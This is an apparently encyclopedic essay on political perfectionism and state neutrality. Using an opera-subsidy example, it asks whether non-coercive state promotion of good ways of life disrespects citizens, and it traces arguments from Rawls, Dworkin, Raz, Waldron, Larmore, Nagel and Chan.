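# Does state support for valuable ways of life disrespect citizens even without force?

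## What it means to promote good lives without force

Perfectionism, in political philosophy, is the view that the state may, or should, promote valuable ways of life and discourage worthless ones because of their worth. Despite the name, contemporary perfectionists rarely if ever hold that citizens ought to become perfect human beings, as the philosopher Franz Mang notes in *Perfectionism, Political Justification, and Confucianism*. They want policies that help people to flourish. Mang's examples, familiar from most liberal countries, are support for galleries and museums, conservation of nature, free access to reading materials, and warnings about recreational drugs.

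Their opponents are neutralists, also called anti-perfectionists, who hold that the state must not justify its actions by claiming that some ways of life are better than others. Neutralists want the state to let citizens choose their own conception of the good, meaning their view of what makes a life worth living. ArtsJournal's *liberal arts* (2026) concludes that, on liberal principles, government has no role in the arts. The article also extends the principle to society at large, whereas most philosophers apply neutrality only to the state and leave critics, churches and neighbours free to praise or condemn whatever they like.

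Some perfectionists are liberals. Joseph Raz, the best known of them, holds that the state should help people lead autonomous lives, generally by offering them good options without forcing them to take any. Jonathan Quong's *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) is the main attack on this position. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Quong called liberal perfectionism the most plausible alternative to his own view. But he also argued that an act can be paternalistic without being coercive, and that many of the subsidies liberal perfectionists favour are manipulative.

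Neutralists need not be sceptics about value. Some critics of perfectionism do deny that any way of life is better than another. But according to Steven Wall's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, the more sophisticated critics grant, at least for the sake of argument, that some lives are better, and contend that the state still acts illegitimately when it promotes them. A neutralist may therefore believe that opera deepens a life and still deny that a city may act on that belief.

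### Penalty, subsidy, incentive and endorsement

Suppose a city council holds that belief about opera and wants more residents to enjoy it. It could ban rival entertainments on opera nights, closing the wrestling hall and fining any promoter who defies the ban. It could subsidise tickets, so that a £60 seat sells for £15. It could pay each resident £20 to attend. Or it could praise opera through posters, civic honours for singers and a speech by the mayor.

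The ban removes an option and backs the removal with the threat of a penalty, and liberal perfectionists would normally join neutralists in rejecting it. The subsidy lowers only the price of opera and leaves the wrestling hall open at its old prices. The £20 payment is a stronger incentive, since it gives even people who get nothing from the music a reason to attend. Praise changes neither the options nor their prices, so any influence it has comes from changing what residents believe about opera or about the council's opinion of people who stay away.

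These lines sometimes blur. A cheap ticket and a small payment both change the relative cost of an evening out, and a resident who was indifferent between opera and wrestling may respond to either in the same way. A surcharge on wrestling tickets is harder to classify. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wall counts "attaching penalties" to worthless pursuits among the non-coercive measures, along with subsidies and the creation of new valuable options. "Penalties" here must mean added costs rather than punishments, but a surcharge high enough to keep everyone away would have the same effect as a ban. Non-coercive perfectionism uses only subsidy, provision, incentive and public endorsement, never legal penalties. It matters to the wider argument because perfectionist writers mostly recommend these gentler measures. Wall reports that most of them would allow some coercion for the sake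 of the good but regard it as a clumsy tool.

### Neutrality of effect, aim and justification

A council can subsidise opera for reasons that aren't perfectionist, such as attracting tourists to fill the hotels. The subsidy and ticket prices could be the same as if the council were funding opera because it is valuable, and a wrestling fan would lose out just as much. Whether he has a complaint, and what it is, depends on the kind of neutrality he thinks the council owes him.

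In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten defined the usual accounts of state neutrality. The state violates neutrality of effects when its policy makes one conception of the good more or less successful, relative to some appropriate baseline, and does nothing to offset the difference for rival conceptions. It violates neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make a particular conception more or less successful. It violates neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy involves a judgment about the value of a particular conception.

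The opera case shows how the three kinds of neutrality differ. If the council runs later trams for shift workers and opera audiences happen to grow, it breaches at most neutrality of effects. If it tries to fill the opera house because visitors bring in money, it breaches neutrality of aim, since it is aiming at opera's success, but it respects neutrality of justification, since it has not judged opera to be worthwhile. It breaches neutrality of justification only if its reason is that opera makes for a better life than the alternatives.

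Hardly anyone defends neutrality of effects. Patten objects that almost no policy could satisfy it: basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to survive, and a fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes, yet liberals do not think either group is owed compensation. Neutrality of justification, by contrast, permits too much. Patten imagines legislators who have no idea whether the majority religion is true but establish it anyway, because they expect an official church to strengthen the state's authority. Their reason does not depend on the religion's worth, but most people would still call the policy non-neutral. He therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to give rival conceptions of the good equivalent help or hindrance. Taxing the goods one way of life needs at 15 per cent and those its rival needs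 at 25 per cent would violate this requirement, whatever the legislators intended.

Even so, the dispute over non-coercive perfectionism concerns neutrality of justification, because the complaint is one of disrespect, and disrespect depends heavily on why one party treats another as it does. A wrestling fan who loses out because the council wants to help the hotel trade may be unlucky, or even unfairly treated, but the council has not judged the worth of his pastimes. Neutralists do let the state favour just conceptions of the good over unjust ones. They disagree about which decisions must be neutral. John Rawls, the American philosopher whose work is the starting point for most of them, applied the requirement chiefly to constitutional questions and basic justice, and a ticket subsidy is neither. Quong extends it to all political decisions, so on his version the council's subsidy is open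 to challenge.

A neutral reason can also be a pretext. To test for sincerity, Jack Alexander Hume proposes in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding* that defenders of a policy should be able to show, by accepted methods of evaluation, that it serves its neutral end effectively compared with known alternatives. If a council says it funds opera to fill hotels, but knows that a football tournament would fill them for less money, then filling hotels is probably not its real reason.

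### Compulsory taxes and the lottery case

Some neutralists argue that "non-coercive" perfectionism is in fact coercive, because residents have to pay the taxes that subsidise the opera even if nobody has to attend it. Mang (2013), in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, accepts the point about taxes but distinguishes direct from indirect coercion. He describes John, an adult who rightly thinks that art has no value for him. If the state makes John attend an art course five times a week for three years, on pain of prison, it coerces him directly. If it spends a small part of its tax revenue on museums and voluntary classes, and imprisons only people who refuse to pay their taxes, the coercion is indirect. John can live as he pleases, and the museums are just one more use of money that the state collects anyway for justice and basic rights.

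The distinction is sound but limited. Even Thaddeus Metz, a neutralist whom Mang quotes, concedes that support of this kind is substantially less coercive than older forms of perfectionism. But John still cannot withhold his share, however small, and Mang accepts that the state owes him a justification for taking it. Some writers go further and hold that all state action is coercive. Wall replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* that we would then need to distinguish direct from indirect coercion, and "non-coercive" perfectionism would refer to the indirect kind. The moral question would be the same under either vocabulary.

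A more useful device in the same notes is Wall's stipulation that a voluntary, state-run lottery funds an arts subsidy, which he adds to make the example cleaner. If such a lottery funded the council's support for the opera, nobody would have to buy a lottery ticket or an opera ticket, so the council would force no one in raising the money or in spending it. Critics who would then drop their objection were objecting to taxation, and any who would still object must have something other than force in mind. Official praise provides a similar test without the stipulation, since a speech by the mayor costs almost nothing.

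The lottery case has a real counterpart. Britain's National Lottery put money into the Royal Opera House in Covent Garden, and Fraser Nelson, writing in *The Spectator*, called it perhaps the most egregious transfer of cash from poor people to rich people. Nelson likes opera but objects to who pays for it and who benefits. His complaint applies to lottery tickets as well as taxes, because the proceeds are still public money that could have gone elsewhere. Replacing taxes with a lottery therefore removes only the element of force. Any objection that remains may be about fairness between groups or about disrespect, and the two call for different answers. Equal funding for the wrestling hall might satisfy a critic like Nelson without satisfying someone who thinks the council should not judge pastimes at all.

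### Citizens, their powers and their disagreements

Explaining how a state could disrespect citizens without force requires an account of the person disrespected, and most neutralists take theirs from Rawls. He ascribes two moral powers to citizens. The first is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good. For Rawls, citizens count as equals because each has both powers to the minimum degree that full membership of society requires, even if some use them better than others. A resident who later judges that she wasted most of her evenings still has the second power fully enough to be an equal citizen.

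People who use these powers well still disagree. Rawls calls the sources of such disagreement the burdens of judgment, and Mang's later essay lists six, which the opera case can illustrate. The evidence is complex and conflicting, and it is far from obvious how to show that opera-goers live better. Residents who agree that beauty and company both matter may weigh them differently. Concepts such as "enriching" are vague, with some clear cases and a great many unclear ones. People judge from the whole of their experience, and someone who grew up singing in a choir has learned to listen differently from someone who grew up at ringside. Each side of the question has different kinds of considerations in its favor, so people may have to weigh an aesthetic gain against an obligation to family. And a person who cherishes several things cannot have them all and has no settled order of priority among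 them.

The question may still have a right answer. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports Charles Larmore's view that the burdens support liberal principles without appealing to scepticism or to the doctrine that there are many incompatible true values. They explain how a reasonable person can be mistaken about opera. In Rawls (2005), *Political Liberalism*, reasonable persons offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, and they also accept what follows from the burdens of judgment. Rawls says they therefore think it unreasonable to use political power to "repress" reasonable doctrines different from their own. Subsidising tickets to *Fidelio* does not repress anyone, so a neutralist who wants to rule out the subsidy as well as the ban needs a further premise. Much of the later argument is about what that premise could be.

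Rawls uses the term "comprehensive doctrine" for a systematic religious, moral or philosophical view that covers much or all of life, including what is valuable, what sort of character to have, and how to conduct friendships and families. Catholicism and the liberalisms of Kant and Mill are examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains his argument that no such doctrine can ground the legitimate use of coercive power, because reasonable Muslims and atheists cannot be expected to accept Catholicism as the basis of law, nor Catholics to accept Islam or atheism.

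The belief that opera is worth an evening is much smaller in scope, and a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist could all hold it. It is less clear whether Rawls's argument still applies to it. Dissent's *Should Opera be Subsidized?* opens by asking whether the beauty and grandeur of the Catholic High Mass mean that the state should pay for it. Anyone who thinks so will find it easy to justify subsidising *The Magic Flute*, but anyone who would fund only the opera has to explain why beauty is a sufficient reason there and not for the Mass. The obvious explanation is that the Mass belongs to a comprehensive doctrine and the opera does not. Moderate perfectionists, who rely on piecemeal and widely shared judgments of value, need that explanation to be right.

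Suppose the council uses lottery money to pay for cheap opera seats and openly says it does so because opera makes lives better. Neutralists may call this manipulation, arguing that the council steers residents by changing the prices of their options when it should leave them to decide on the merits. They may call it paternalism, on the ground that the council tries to benefit residents because it judges them unlikely to advance their own good if left to themselves. Political liberals, who hold that liberal politics must not rest on any comprehensive doctrine, may say that the subsidy lacks public justification, since some reasonable citizens could reject the council's reason. Or the objection may be that the council insults people who prefer wrestling, because it denies them equal standing by officially ranking their way of life below another.

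## Public money for the arts and Raz's defence, 1971 to 1989

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls's concern about public funding for opera was who pays for it. He wrote that the principles of justice "do not permit subsidizing universities and institutes, or opera and the theater" for their intrinsic value if the support comes at significant expense to people who get no compensating benefit. He did not object that such support was manipulative, paternalistic or insulting. Within two decades, philosophers were arguing instead about whether a state wrongs its citizens merely by acting on the belief that opera is good for them.

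### Rawls and the unanimous budget

Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing that they may have deep religious or cultural commitments but not which ones. He argues that they would choose equal liberty and refuse to let the state maximise human excellence in art, science and culture, because whoever applied that standard might later decide that it required curbing their religion. He argues this while accepting that comparisons of intrinsic value "can obviously be made", and that one person's work is often beyond question better than another's.

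The argument works well against a state that maximises excellence, but much less well against a council that subsidises tickets. Rawls admits that perfectionism is hard to argue against when excellence is only one consideration among several and carries moderate weight. He replies that standards of excellence are too imprecise for public use, and that people tend to invoke them when they have no better reason to restrict conduct they dislike. But his example is a ban on sexual relationships that some people call degrading. Someone behind the veil has good reason to fear such a ban, but little reason to fear that subsidised seats at *Fidelio* will restrict her liberty.

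She may fear the tax bill. Rawls allows compulsory taxes only for the purposes of justice, which include securing equal liberties and improving the long-term prospects of the worst-off. A council could therefore pay for a music school if the school did enough for poor children. The economist Michael Rushton (2000), in *Public Funding of Controversial Art*, adds that Rawls gives each generation a duty to pass on its knowledge and culture to the next, but no duty to expand them. On Rawls's view, any further money for opera must come from ticket sales or donors.

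Rawls leaves one other route open, an "exchange branch" of government. This separate representative body would pay for public goods, which markets undersupply because people benefit from them whether or not they pay. It would follow a rule Rawls takes from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. Anyone who proposes spending must also propose how to share the cost, and the proposal passes only if everyone, or nearly everyone, agrees.

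Suppose a town of 10,000 people could keep an opera company running for £100,000 a year. The company is worth £60 a year to 2,000 of them and nothing to the rest. A flat tax of £10 each would raise the money, but it would leave 8,000 people worse off, and they would vote it down. Charging only the 2,000, at £50 each, would raise the same sum and leave nobody worse off, so it could pass. If the company were worth only £40 to each of the 2,000, they would pay at most £80,000 in total. No way of dividing the cost could then win everyone's consent, and Rawls would call the spending wasteful.

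Under this scheme nobody pays without consenting, so Rawls doesn't restrict people's reasons for voting yes. They may vote for the opera because they think it is one of the great human achievements. His objection is therefore to compulsion and unfair burdens, and it seems not to apply to the lottery case, where nobody has to contribute.

The scheme has practical problems, some of which Rawls concedes. Each of the 2,000 admirers has a motive to understate what the company is worth to her, and people with more bargaining power can hold out for better terms. Hume adds a dilemma about access. If the council cannot keep anyone out, residents who declined to pay will benefit anyway. If it can, say by charging non-contributors at the park gate, doing so may defeat the purpose of a public park. Opera fits the scheme awkwardly for another reason, because an opera house can turn away people without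 tickets. Opera's admirers can buy their seats at full price, so the exchange branch is needed only if opera also benefits people who never go.

### Dworkin's turn to equal respect

Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, gave neutralists an objection to state support that does not depend on its cost to taxpayers. In *Liberalism*, Dworkin (1978) starts from the idea that a government must treat its citizens as equals, with equal concern and respect, and distinguishes two ways of understanding this. On the first, a government treats each citizen as a good and wise person would wish to be treated, which requires a view of the good life. On the second, which Dworkin takes to be the liberal position, it keeps its decisions, as far as possible, independent of any view about what gives value to life. He reasons that citizens have different conceptions of the good, so a government that prefers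 one, because officials think it superior or because more people hold it, does not treat all of them as equals.

On this view, the wrestling fan has a complaint even in the lottery case, or when the mayor only praises opera. Dworkin thus made it possible to say that a state can disrespect people without forcing them to do anything.

It is less clear that Dworkin showed it to be true. A doctor treats her patients as equals by giving each the treatment she thinks will work, and nobody expects her to be neutral between antibiotics and crystals. Neutralists can answer that patients come to the doctor for her judgment, whereas the wrestling fan never asked the council to judge how he spends his evenings. That is a fair answer, but it makes the wrong depend on interference in the fan's own business, and a neutralist would have to explain how a cheaper ticket to something else interferes with that.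 In the essay, Dworkin said he was proposing a theory of what liberalism is. A perfectionist could accept his description of liberals and still prefer the other understanding of equality.

Dworkin also wanted the state to pay for art. Rushton quotes him admitting this near the start of "Can a Liberal State Support Art?", a talk he first gave at the Metropolitan Museum in New York and later collected in *A Matter of Principle* (1985). By then he had a principle that seemed to forbid such funding. Hume quotes the same essay for the rule that no government may justify its spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is more worthwhile than watching football on television.

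One way round the rule is to ask what people want and pay for that, as economists propose. Dworkin thinks this question has no clear answer for culture, because the culture people grow up in shapes what they want. We cannot sensibly ask somebody raised in a town without music how much a musical tradition would be worth to her. He turns from particular works to what he calls the structure of a culture, the stock of forms and possibilities people draw on to make and enjoy them. Similarly, speakers of a language say different things in it and disagree about which are worth saying, but all of them lose if the language becomes poorer. Dworkin proposes that the state protect a rich structure, "one that multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value", as a trustee for the people who will live in it later.

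This takes him further than Rawls, because he thinks a culture stays rich only if it keeps innovating, so the state may pay for new work as well as museums. He also argues that taxpayers who never go to the opera benefit indirectly, because popular culture borrows from high culture. For example, a wrestler's entrance music may come from high culture without his fans knowing it.

### Whether a rich culture is a neutral aim

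Dworkin's proposal appears to satisfy neutrality of justification, because a council that follows it never has to claim that opera-goers live better than wrestling fans. The council funds opera because opera adds possibilities to the culture that would otherwise disappear, and it might fund an endangered style of wrestling for the same reason.

The difficulty comes when the council has to decide what counts as richness. A hundred new scratch card designs would give residents more options, but hardly anyone would say they enriched the culture. Officials who fund an experimental string quartet and turn down the scratch cards must think that the quartet offers a distinct and valuable opportunity and the cards do not. Reviewing *A Matter of Principle* in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams noted that Dworkin's conclusion holds only if the state does not support one kind of art as more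 excellent than another. He hoped Dworkin would next show how to administer such a policy.

Even if officials tried to avoid these judgments by counting only variety and complexity, they would still have to assume that people are better off with more complex forms of life open to them, and some reasonable people disagree. Members of an austere religious community may believe that an abundance of entertainment distracts people from the few things that matter. Dworkin's appeal to future generations doesn't answer their objection, since they would disagree just as much about what to leave to their grandchildren.

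Rushton reports Samuel Black's view that only Rawls's conclusion about arts funding is coherent, given the liberal principles Rawls and Dworkin share. Harry Brighouse adds a principle of publicity, which requires that reasonable citizens be able to understand and examine the government's actual reasons. He thinks liberals can justify preserving a culture and passing it on, but that their justification for funding beyond this is insecure. Rushton himself finds Dworkin unconvincing and suspects that Dworkin wanted liberal theory to support a conclusion that is not liberal.

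Dworkin later relaxed the principle. In a footnote to his Tanner Lectures, he allowed that a state that has met the requirements of justice may use public money to save art that could not survive in the market. His reason was that art improves the value of the lives available in the community, which is a perfectionist reason, though a modest one. Someone who accepts it can still object to the council's opera scheme because the town is unjust in other ways, but no longer simply because the council thinks opera is worth having.

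### Raz's case for providing good options

Joseph Raz had already avoided Dworkin's difficulty more directly, by giving up neutrality. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he argues that anyone who cares about freedom should want the state to support good ways of life. He still regards his view as liberal because, as *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* explains, he gives the most prominent place to autonomy as an intrinsic human good.

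Raz begins by claiming that political action should enable people to pursue valid conceptions of the good. He thinks that, at least under modern conditions, a good life is in large part an autonomous one, in which a person is part author of her life and shapes it through successive choices. So the state should help people to be autonomous. Quong lists the three conditions that Raz thinks autonomy requires in his interview with Marshall.

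To be autonomous, a person needs, first, the mental abilities to understand her options and choose among them. She also needs an adequate range of options. Raz gives the example of a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. His other example is a woman who shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so that every decision she makes is about staying alive. Both make choices, but neither is autonomous, because his choices are all trivial and hers are all forced on her by danger. An adequate range must therefore include options of different kinds, with both large and small consequences.

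The third condition is independence. Raz writes that coercion and manipulation "subject the will of one person to that of ..." (quoted in Billingham 2017, *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*). The people in the pit and on the island would satisfy this condition, since no one else put them there or controls what they do. A courtier with many good options may fail it if someone else controls what the courtier does.

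Raz then adds the premise that makes him a perfectionist, which is that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it to pursue something good. He thinks it obvious that someone who does wrong autonomously is not morally better than someone who does the same wrong without being autonomous, and is if anything worse. So autonomy gives the state no reason to keep bad options available, and the state has good reason to care which options people have.

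Even if freely choosing a worthless pastime has no value, Raz gives two reasons why the state should not ban it. First, coercion violates a person's independence and expresses domination and disrespect towards them. Second, criminal penalties are indiscriminate. Prison stops a man from running an illegal wrestling hall, but it also stops him from raising his children or joining a choir. Raz therefore accepts the harm principle, according to which the state may use coercion only to prevent harm.

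Quong objects that this protection depends too much on the fact that prisons block good options as well as bad ones. Suppose the government could hypnotise people so that they never thought of choosing a bad option. This would block no good options, and Quong thinks Raz's argument would permit it. Raz can reply that hypnosis is clearly manipulation. Somebody who takes up the cello after the state has erased the alternatives from her mind is less the author of her playing, even though playing the cello is good. This reply works only if independence matters for the good choices that remain, and Raz has reason to say that it does. But it commits him to taking manipulation very seriously, which matters when the state uses money to influence people's choices.

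Raz's ban on coercion still allows the state to do a great deal. Raz thinks that because everyone needs an adequate range of valuable options, people have duties to secure such a range for one another, and he counts a failure to fulfil these duties as a harm. The state may therefore collect taxes for this purpose without breaching the harm principle. Raz's answer to the complaint about compulsory payment is that the wrestling fan, in paying his taxes, fulfils a duty he already owes to his neighbours.

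People cannot create most of these options alone. Raz's example is monogamous marriage, which a couple can practise only in a culture that recognises it. *The “Truncated Autonomy” of Raz’s Liberal Perfectionism* (2011) quotes Alan Brudner's summary of the idea, that autonomy is a common good because it depends on a public culture with a wide range of valuable pursuits. The measures Raz has in mind are mostly mild, such as honours for artists, grants for community centres and a heavier tax on hunting than on other pastimes.

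However, the duty concerns only the range of options as a whole, and nobody's autonomy depends on any particular option. A town that loses its opera company but keeps its choirs, theatres, football clubs and libraries still offers an adequate range, so the council would need some further reason to save the opera.

### Respect for people who reject the state's view

Dworkin's charge still stands, because the council acts on a view of the good that the wrestling fan rejects. Raz can reply that people adopt goals because they think them worthwhile, and do better in life only if they are right. The fan loves wrestling for its skill and drama. If he came to believe that it had neither, he would want to find something better to do, and would not want others to humour him. He and the council are therefore both asking which pastimes are worthwhile.

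Raz can also point out that neutralists act on contested views. A libertarian who rejects redistribution must still pay taxes to fund it, and few neutralists think this disrespects him. They must therefore explain why the state can respect citizens while acting on a disputed judgment about justice, but not while acting on one about opera.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the fan can care about living well and still want to work out for himself what that involves. Someone doing a crossword likewise wants the right answers but may resent having them read out to her. Raz's best response is that the council has only given the fan another option to consider. That is true of a subsidy that keeps the opera open, but it is harder to say of a payment designed to get the fan to attend.

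### Waldron on prices and merits

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, argued in "Autonomy and Perfectionism in Raz's *Morality of Freedom*" (1989) that taxes and subsidies aimed at steering choice distort a person's own assessment of an option's merits. Mang's *Beyond Public Reason Liberalism* (2015) lists the article among the sources of the paternalism charge.

The £20 payment for attending the opera is the clearest case. A resident choosing between opera and wrestling would ordinarily think about the music, the spectacle and the company. The council believes the music makes opera the better choice, but instead of telling her so, it offers her a reason unrelated to the music. She may go to *Fidelio* without having changed her mind about it. This success should be awkward for Raz, since he wants people's good choices to be their own.

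One reply is that nobody chooses on merits alone. If opera costs £60 and wrestling £20, the resident was already considering price before the council did anything. Waldron's defenders can answer that she ought to consider an ordinary price, because it reflects the labour and materials that her evening takes from other uses, and a subsidy hides some of that cost. But this answer assumes that the original prices were fair, and they also reflect how wealth is distributed and how many other people share her tastes.

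Billingham develops a stronger reply on Raz's behalf to Quong's later, more formal version of the charge. If citizens owe one another an adequate range of options, then a situation without that range is not a fair starting point, and a subsidy that corrects it does not manipulate anyone. Billingham accepts that this reply fails where people would have adequate options without the state's help.

Much therefore depends on what a subsidy is for. If the opera company would close without £100,000 a year, the money preserves an option that residents can assess and are free to dislike. If the company is secure and the council spends the same sum on drawing people away from wrestling, Waldron's complaint applies fully. The heavier tax on hunting is a problem for Raz because it adds nothing to anyone's options and works by making people less inclined to hunt. To defend it, he would have to say that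 the choice to hunt has too little value to deserve protection from such pressure, and a perfectionist who wanted to ban hunting could start from the same premise.

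## The demand for reasons all can accept, and Chan's moderate perfectionism, 1987 to 2013

Charles Larmore, Thomas Nagel and Rawls all looked to the reasons a state can give people who disagree with it to explain why a tax for the opera might disrespect a citizen when a tax for the poor does not. On their view, a wrestling fan who has to live under the council's decisions can demand reasons he could accept, and "opera makes lives better" may not be one of them.

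### Respect as a demand for reasons

In *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), Larmore began from how people ordinarily argue. When two people disagree about one point but still want to solve a larger problem together, each puts the disputed point aside and looks for something they both believe. Larmore thought that equal respect requires the state to do the same, because every citizen has his own perspective and can expect an explanation that makes sense from within it. A council that followed his advice would justify funding opera by its benefits to the hotel trade rather than by the worth of opera. As Mang notes, Larmore accepted that a state could justify some of the policies perfectionists want in this neutral way.

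Larmore's rule is a way to keep a conversation going, but it gives someone with enough votes no reason to bother. Nagel (1987), in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, stated this difficulty as sharply as any opponent of liberalism. If a man believes that his faith saves souls, why should he let other people's mistaken rejection of it limit what he does for them through the state?

Nagel's answer starts from force. He says he has no ground for complaint if someone prays for his soul, even if he would rather have had a subscription to *Playboy*, but he objects when the believer wants to make him attend church or pay for its upkeep. Nagel draws on Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. He argues that forcing someone to serve an end he cannot share treats him merely as a means, even if the end is his own good.

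Nagel then asks how a Catholic should describe a law against Protestant worship. The Catholic may believe that the law saves Protestants from damnation, promotes the true faith, and stops Protestants from practising their religion. Protestants will deny that it saves anybody or that the faith it promotes is true. But both sides agree that it stops people from practising their religion, and both think this is a bad thing to do to someone, so Nagel makes this the description that counts in politics. He rejects the more general description that the law stops people from doing what they want, because many reasonable people deny that satisfying a desire is good regardless of what the desire is for.

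The Catholic may answer that stopping a religious practice is bad only if the religion is true. Nagel replies that the Catholic can keep his belief, but when nobody else can check it, appealing to its truth amounts, from the outside, to appealing to the fact that he believes it. To use a belief to support force, a person must be able to give others the same grounds he has for it. If they still disagree, he must also expect that an identifiable error in their evidence or reasoning explains the disagreement, not just that they have missed the truth. Faith and revelation fail these conditions, but most factual disputes and many moral ones meet them, even if they remain unsettled. Nagel later gave up this theory of evidence, but in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) he still held that a state must be able to justify its force to the people who live under it.

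Opera is hard to place on either side of Nagel's line. An admirer can play the wrestling fan the quartet from *Fidelio* and point out that four characters sing the same melody while feeling four different things. If he is unmoved, she may blame unfamiliarity, which he can test by listening again. But if he still finds nothing in the music once he knows it well, she may have only her own response to offer, and the dispute starts to look like one about faith. Nagel lists "a devotee of aesthetic perfection" alongside the Catholic among people who should not impose their conception of the good. Yet he also says that public and objective standards can sometimes show that satisfying a desire is worthless or harmful, so he doesn't exclude every judgment about what is good for people.

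Nagel's argument also depends on force. A tax for the opera resembles a compulsory payment for the upkeep of a church, and Nagel mentions taxes as one way a state exacts support. But if a voluntary lottery pays for the opera, the council is more like the neighbour who prays, because it offers people something it considers good and makes nobody take part. Nagel saw no objection to private persons doing this, so a neutralist who objects to lottery-funded opera must identify something special about the state.

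Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) offers a possible reason to object to state support even without force. He held that political power is the power of citizens as a collective body. If so, the council acts in the wrestling fan's name even when it doesn't spend his money, and he may object to what it does.

### Rawls's test and its scope

Rawls derived a test of legitimacy from this idea of political power. Legitimacy is the state's moral standing to impose duties on citizens and enforce them. Under the test, citizens should use their shared power only for reasons they can reasonably expect one another to endorse, a requirement philosophers call public justification. Rawls added a "duty of civility", a moral rather than legal duty to explain one's position on fundamental questions in terms of such reasons. Citizens may offer religious arguments at any time, provided they also give sufficient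 public reasons in due course.

In his later essay on Confucianism, Mang sets out the case against perfectionism that many philosophers have built from this material. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. People can reasonably disagree about the good life.
2. The state should give each citizen due respect when it justifies its use of political power.
3. So the state may not appeal to any conception of the good life when it justifies its use of political power, at least on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice.
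4. Perfectionist policies inevitably appeal to some conception of the good life.
5. So the state may not adopt perfectionist policies, at least on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice.

Premises 1 and 2 do not establish 3, since two friends can respect each other while each acts on judgments the other disputes. Larmore and Nagel tried to supply the missing premise: anyone who uses power over a person owes him reasons he can accept.

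The phrase that begins "at least" limits the demand, because Rawls required public reasons only on fundamental questions such as who may vote, which religions to tolerate and who may own property. He listed national parks, the protection of species, and funds for museums and the arts among the less fundamental questions. His duty of civility therefore allows residents to vote for the opera subsidy because they think opera enriches life. A neutralist who wants to apply the argument to that subsidy must extend it further than Rawls did.

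### Chan's piecemeal judgments

Joseph Chan, a political theorist from Hong Kong, challenged the argument's central term, "conception of the good life." In "Legitimacy, Unanimity, and Perfectionism" (2000), he asks why the state should not help people to live well, given that they care how well their lives go. Neutralists answer that state support for an ideal is illegitimate because citizens of a plural society will not agree on that ideal. They add that a state could keep a contested ideal in place only by oppression. Chan thinks both answers are plausible if a conception of the good life is something like a religion, which demands its followers' whole allegiance, but the term also covers much else.

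Chan distinguishes agency goods, prudential goods and ways of life, according to de Araujo, Mauricio Junior and colleagues (2024), in *A compatibilidade entre o perfeccionismo moderado de Joseph Chan*. Agency goods are virtues or dispositions that partly constitute a good life, such as courage, sincerity and the use of reason. Prudential goods contribute to a good life, and include knowledge, human relationships and aesthetic experience. A way of life is a person's whole pattern of living, which ranks these goods and realises them in a particular way. A concert pianist and a village doctor may both value music, friendship and knowledge, but rank them differently and pursue them by different means.

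Chan thinks people rarely have reasonable disagreements about whether agency and prudential goods are good, though they may well disagree about their relative weight. He allows local comparisons between ways of life, but he would not let the state rank them all, and he doubts that any liberal perfectionist would want it to. In his example of a local comparison, one person is intelligent, upright, gifted in music and philosophy, and happy in her family and friends. The other is an addict who gives up every other good to spend all his time chasing the drug. Chan thinks no reasonable person would deny that the first life is better.

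The state can therefore make specific judgments about agency goods, prudential goods and particular ways of life without adopting a comprehensive doctrine that orders them all. Chan calls it extreme perfectionism when a state promotes such a doctrine, and moderate perfectionism when it relies only on the specific judgments. Chan claims that Rawls's definition of perfectionism and the arguments attached to it rule out only the extreme kind.

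If he is right, the numbered argument depends on an ambiguity in "the good life", and no single reading of the phrase makes both Premise 1 and Premise 4 plainly true. Premise 1 is plainly true when the phrase means a complete ranking of goods, but much less plainly true when it means the claim that friendship or music is good for people. Premise 4 is plainly true only on the second kind of reading, because perfectionist policies always rely on some claim about what is good for people but need not rely on a complete ranking.

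Chan also points out that neutralists themselves rely on substantive values, including autonomy, equality, reasonableness and respect for persons. This argument is weaker, because a political liberal can answer that he uses these values to settle how people should treat one another, not to tell them what makes a life worth living.

The example of the addict also has limits. The addict has lost nearly every good on anyone's list, so observers can agree that his life is going badly however they rank those goods. But opera and wrestling both offer spectacle, company and some kind of skill, so knowing that aesthetic experience is good is not enough to show that a council should support one over the other.

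### Who promotes the good, and who must agree

Chan's perfectionism is moderate in its methods as well as its judgments. De Araujo and colleagues explain that he wants the state to use non-coercive means and to weigh promoting good lives against other values. He also distinguishes state-centred perfectionism, in which the state is the main promoter of the good, from multi-centred perfectionism, in which it assists the families, associations and charities that already promote it. Wall cites Chan for this distinction in the notes to his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry.

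A state-centred council would run the opera house, hire the singers and choose the programme. A multi-centred one might match every pound that an opera society raises, and do the same for choirs and boxing clubs. The multi-centred approach gives officials less power and leaves most artistic decisions to people who know the art. It also brings Chan closer to his opponents, since neutralists don't object when private associations promote the good among their members. But they still disagree, because the council must decide which associations deserve matching funds, and unless it is willing to match donations to a scratch card club, it must judge the value of what they offer.

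The "unanimity" in Chan's title is the idea that a state acts legitimately only if every reasonable citizen could agree to what it does. Nagel had already found this too strict for ordinary policy. Reasonable people disagree about schools, health care, defence and the environment, so he thought it would be "impossibly restrictive" to require premises nobody could reasonably reject. He looked for unanimity at a higher level instead. People who disagree about a policy may all have reason to accept the arrangement for deciding it, and on a wide range of questions he thought it acceptable to let a majority's preferences prevail.

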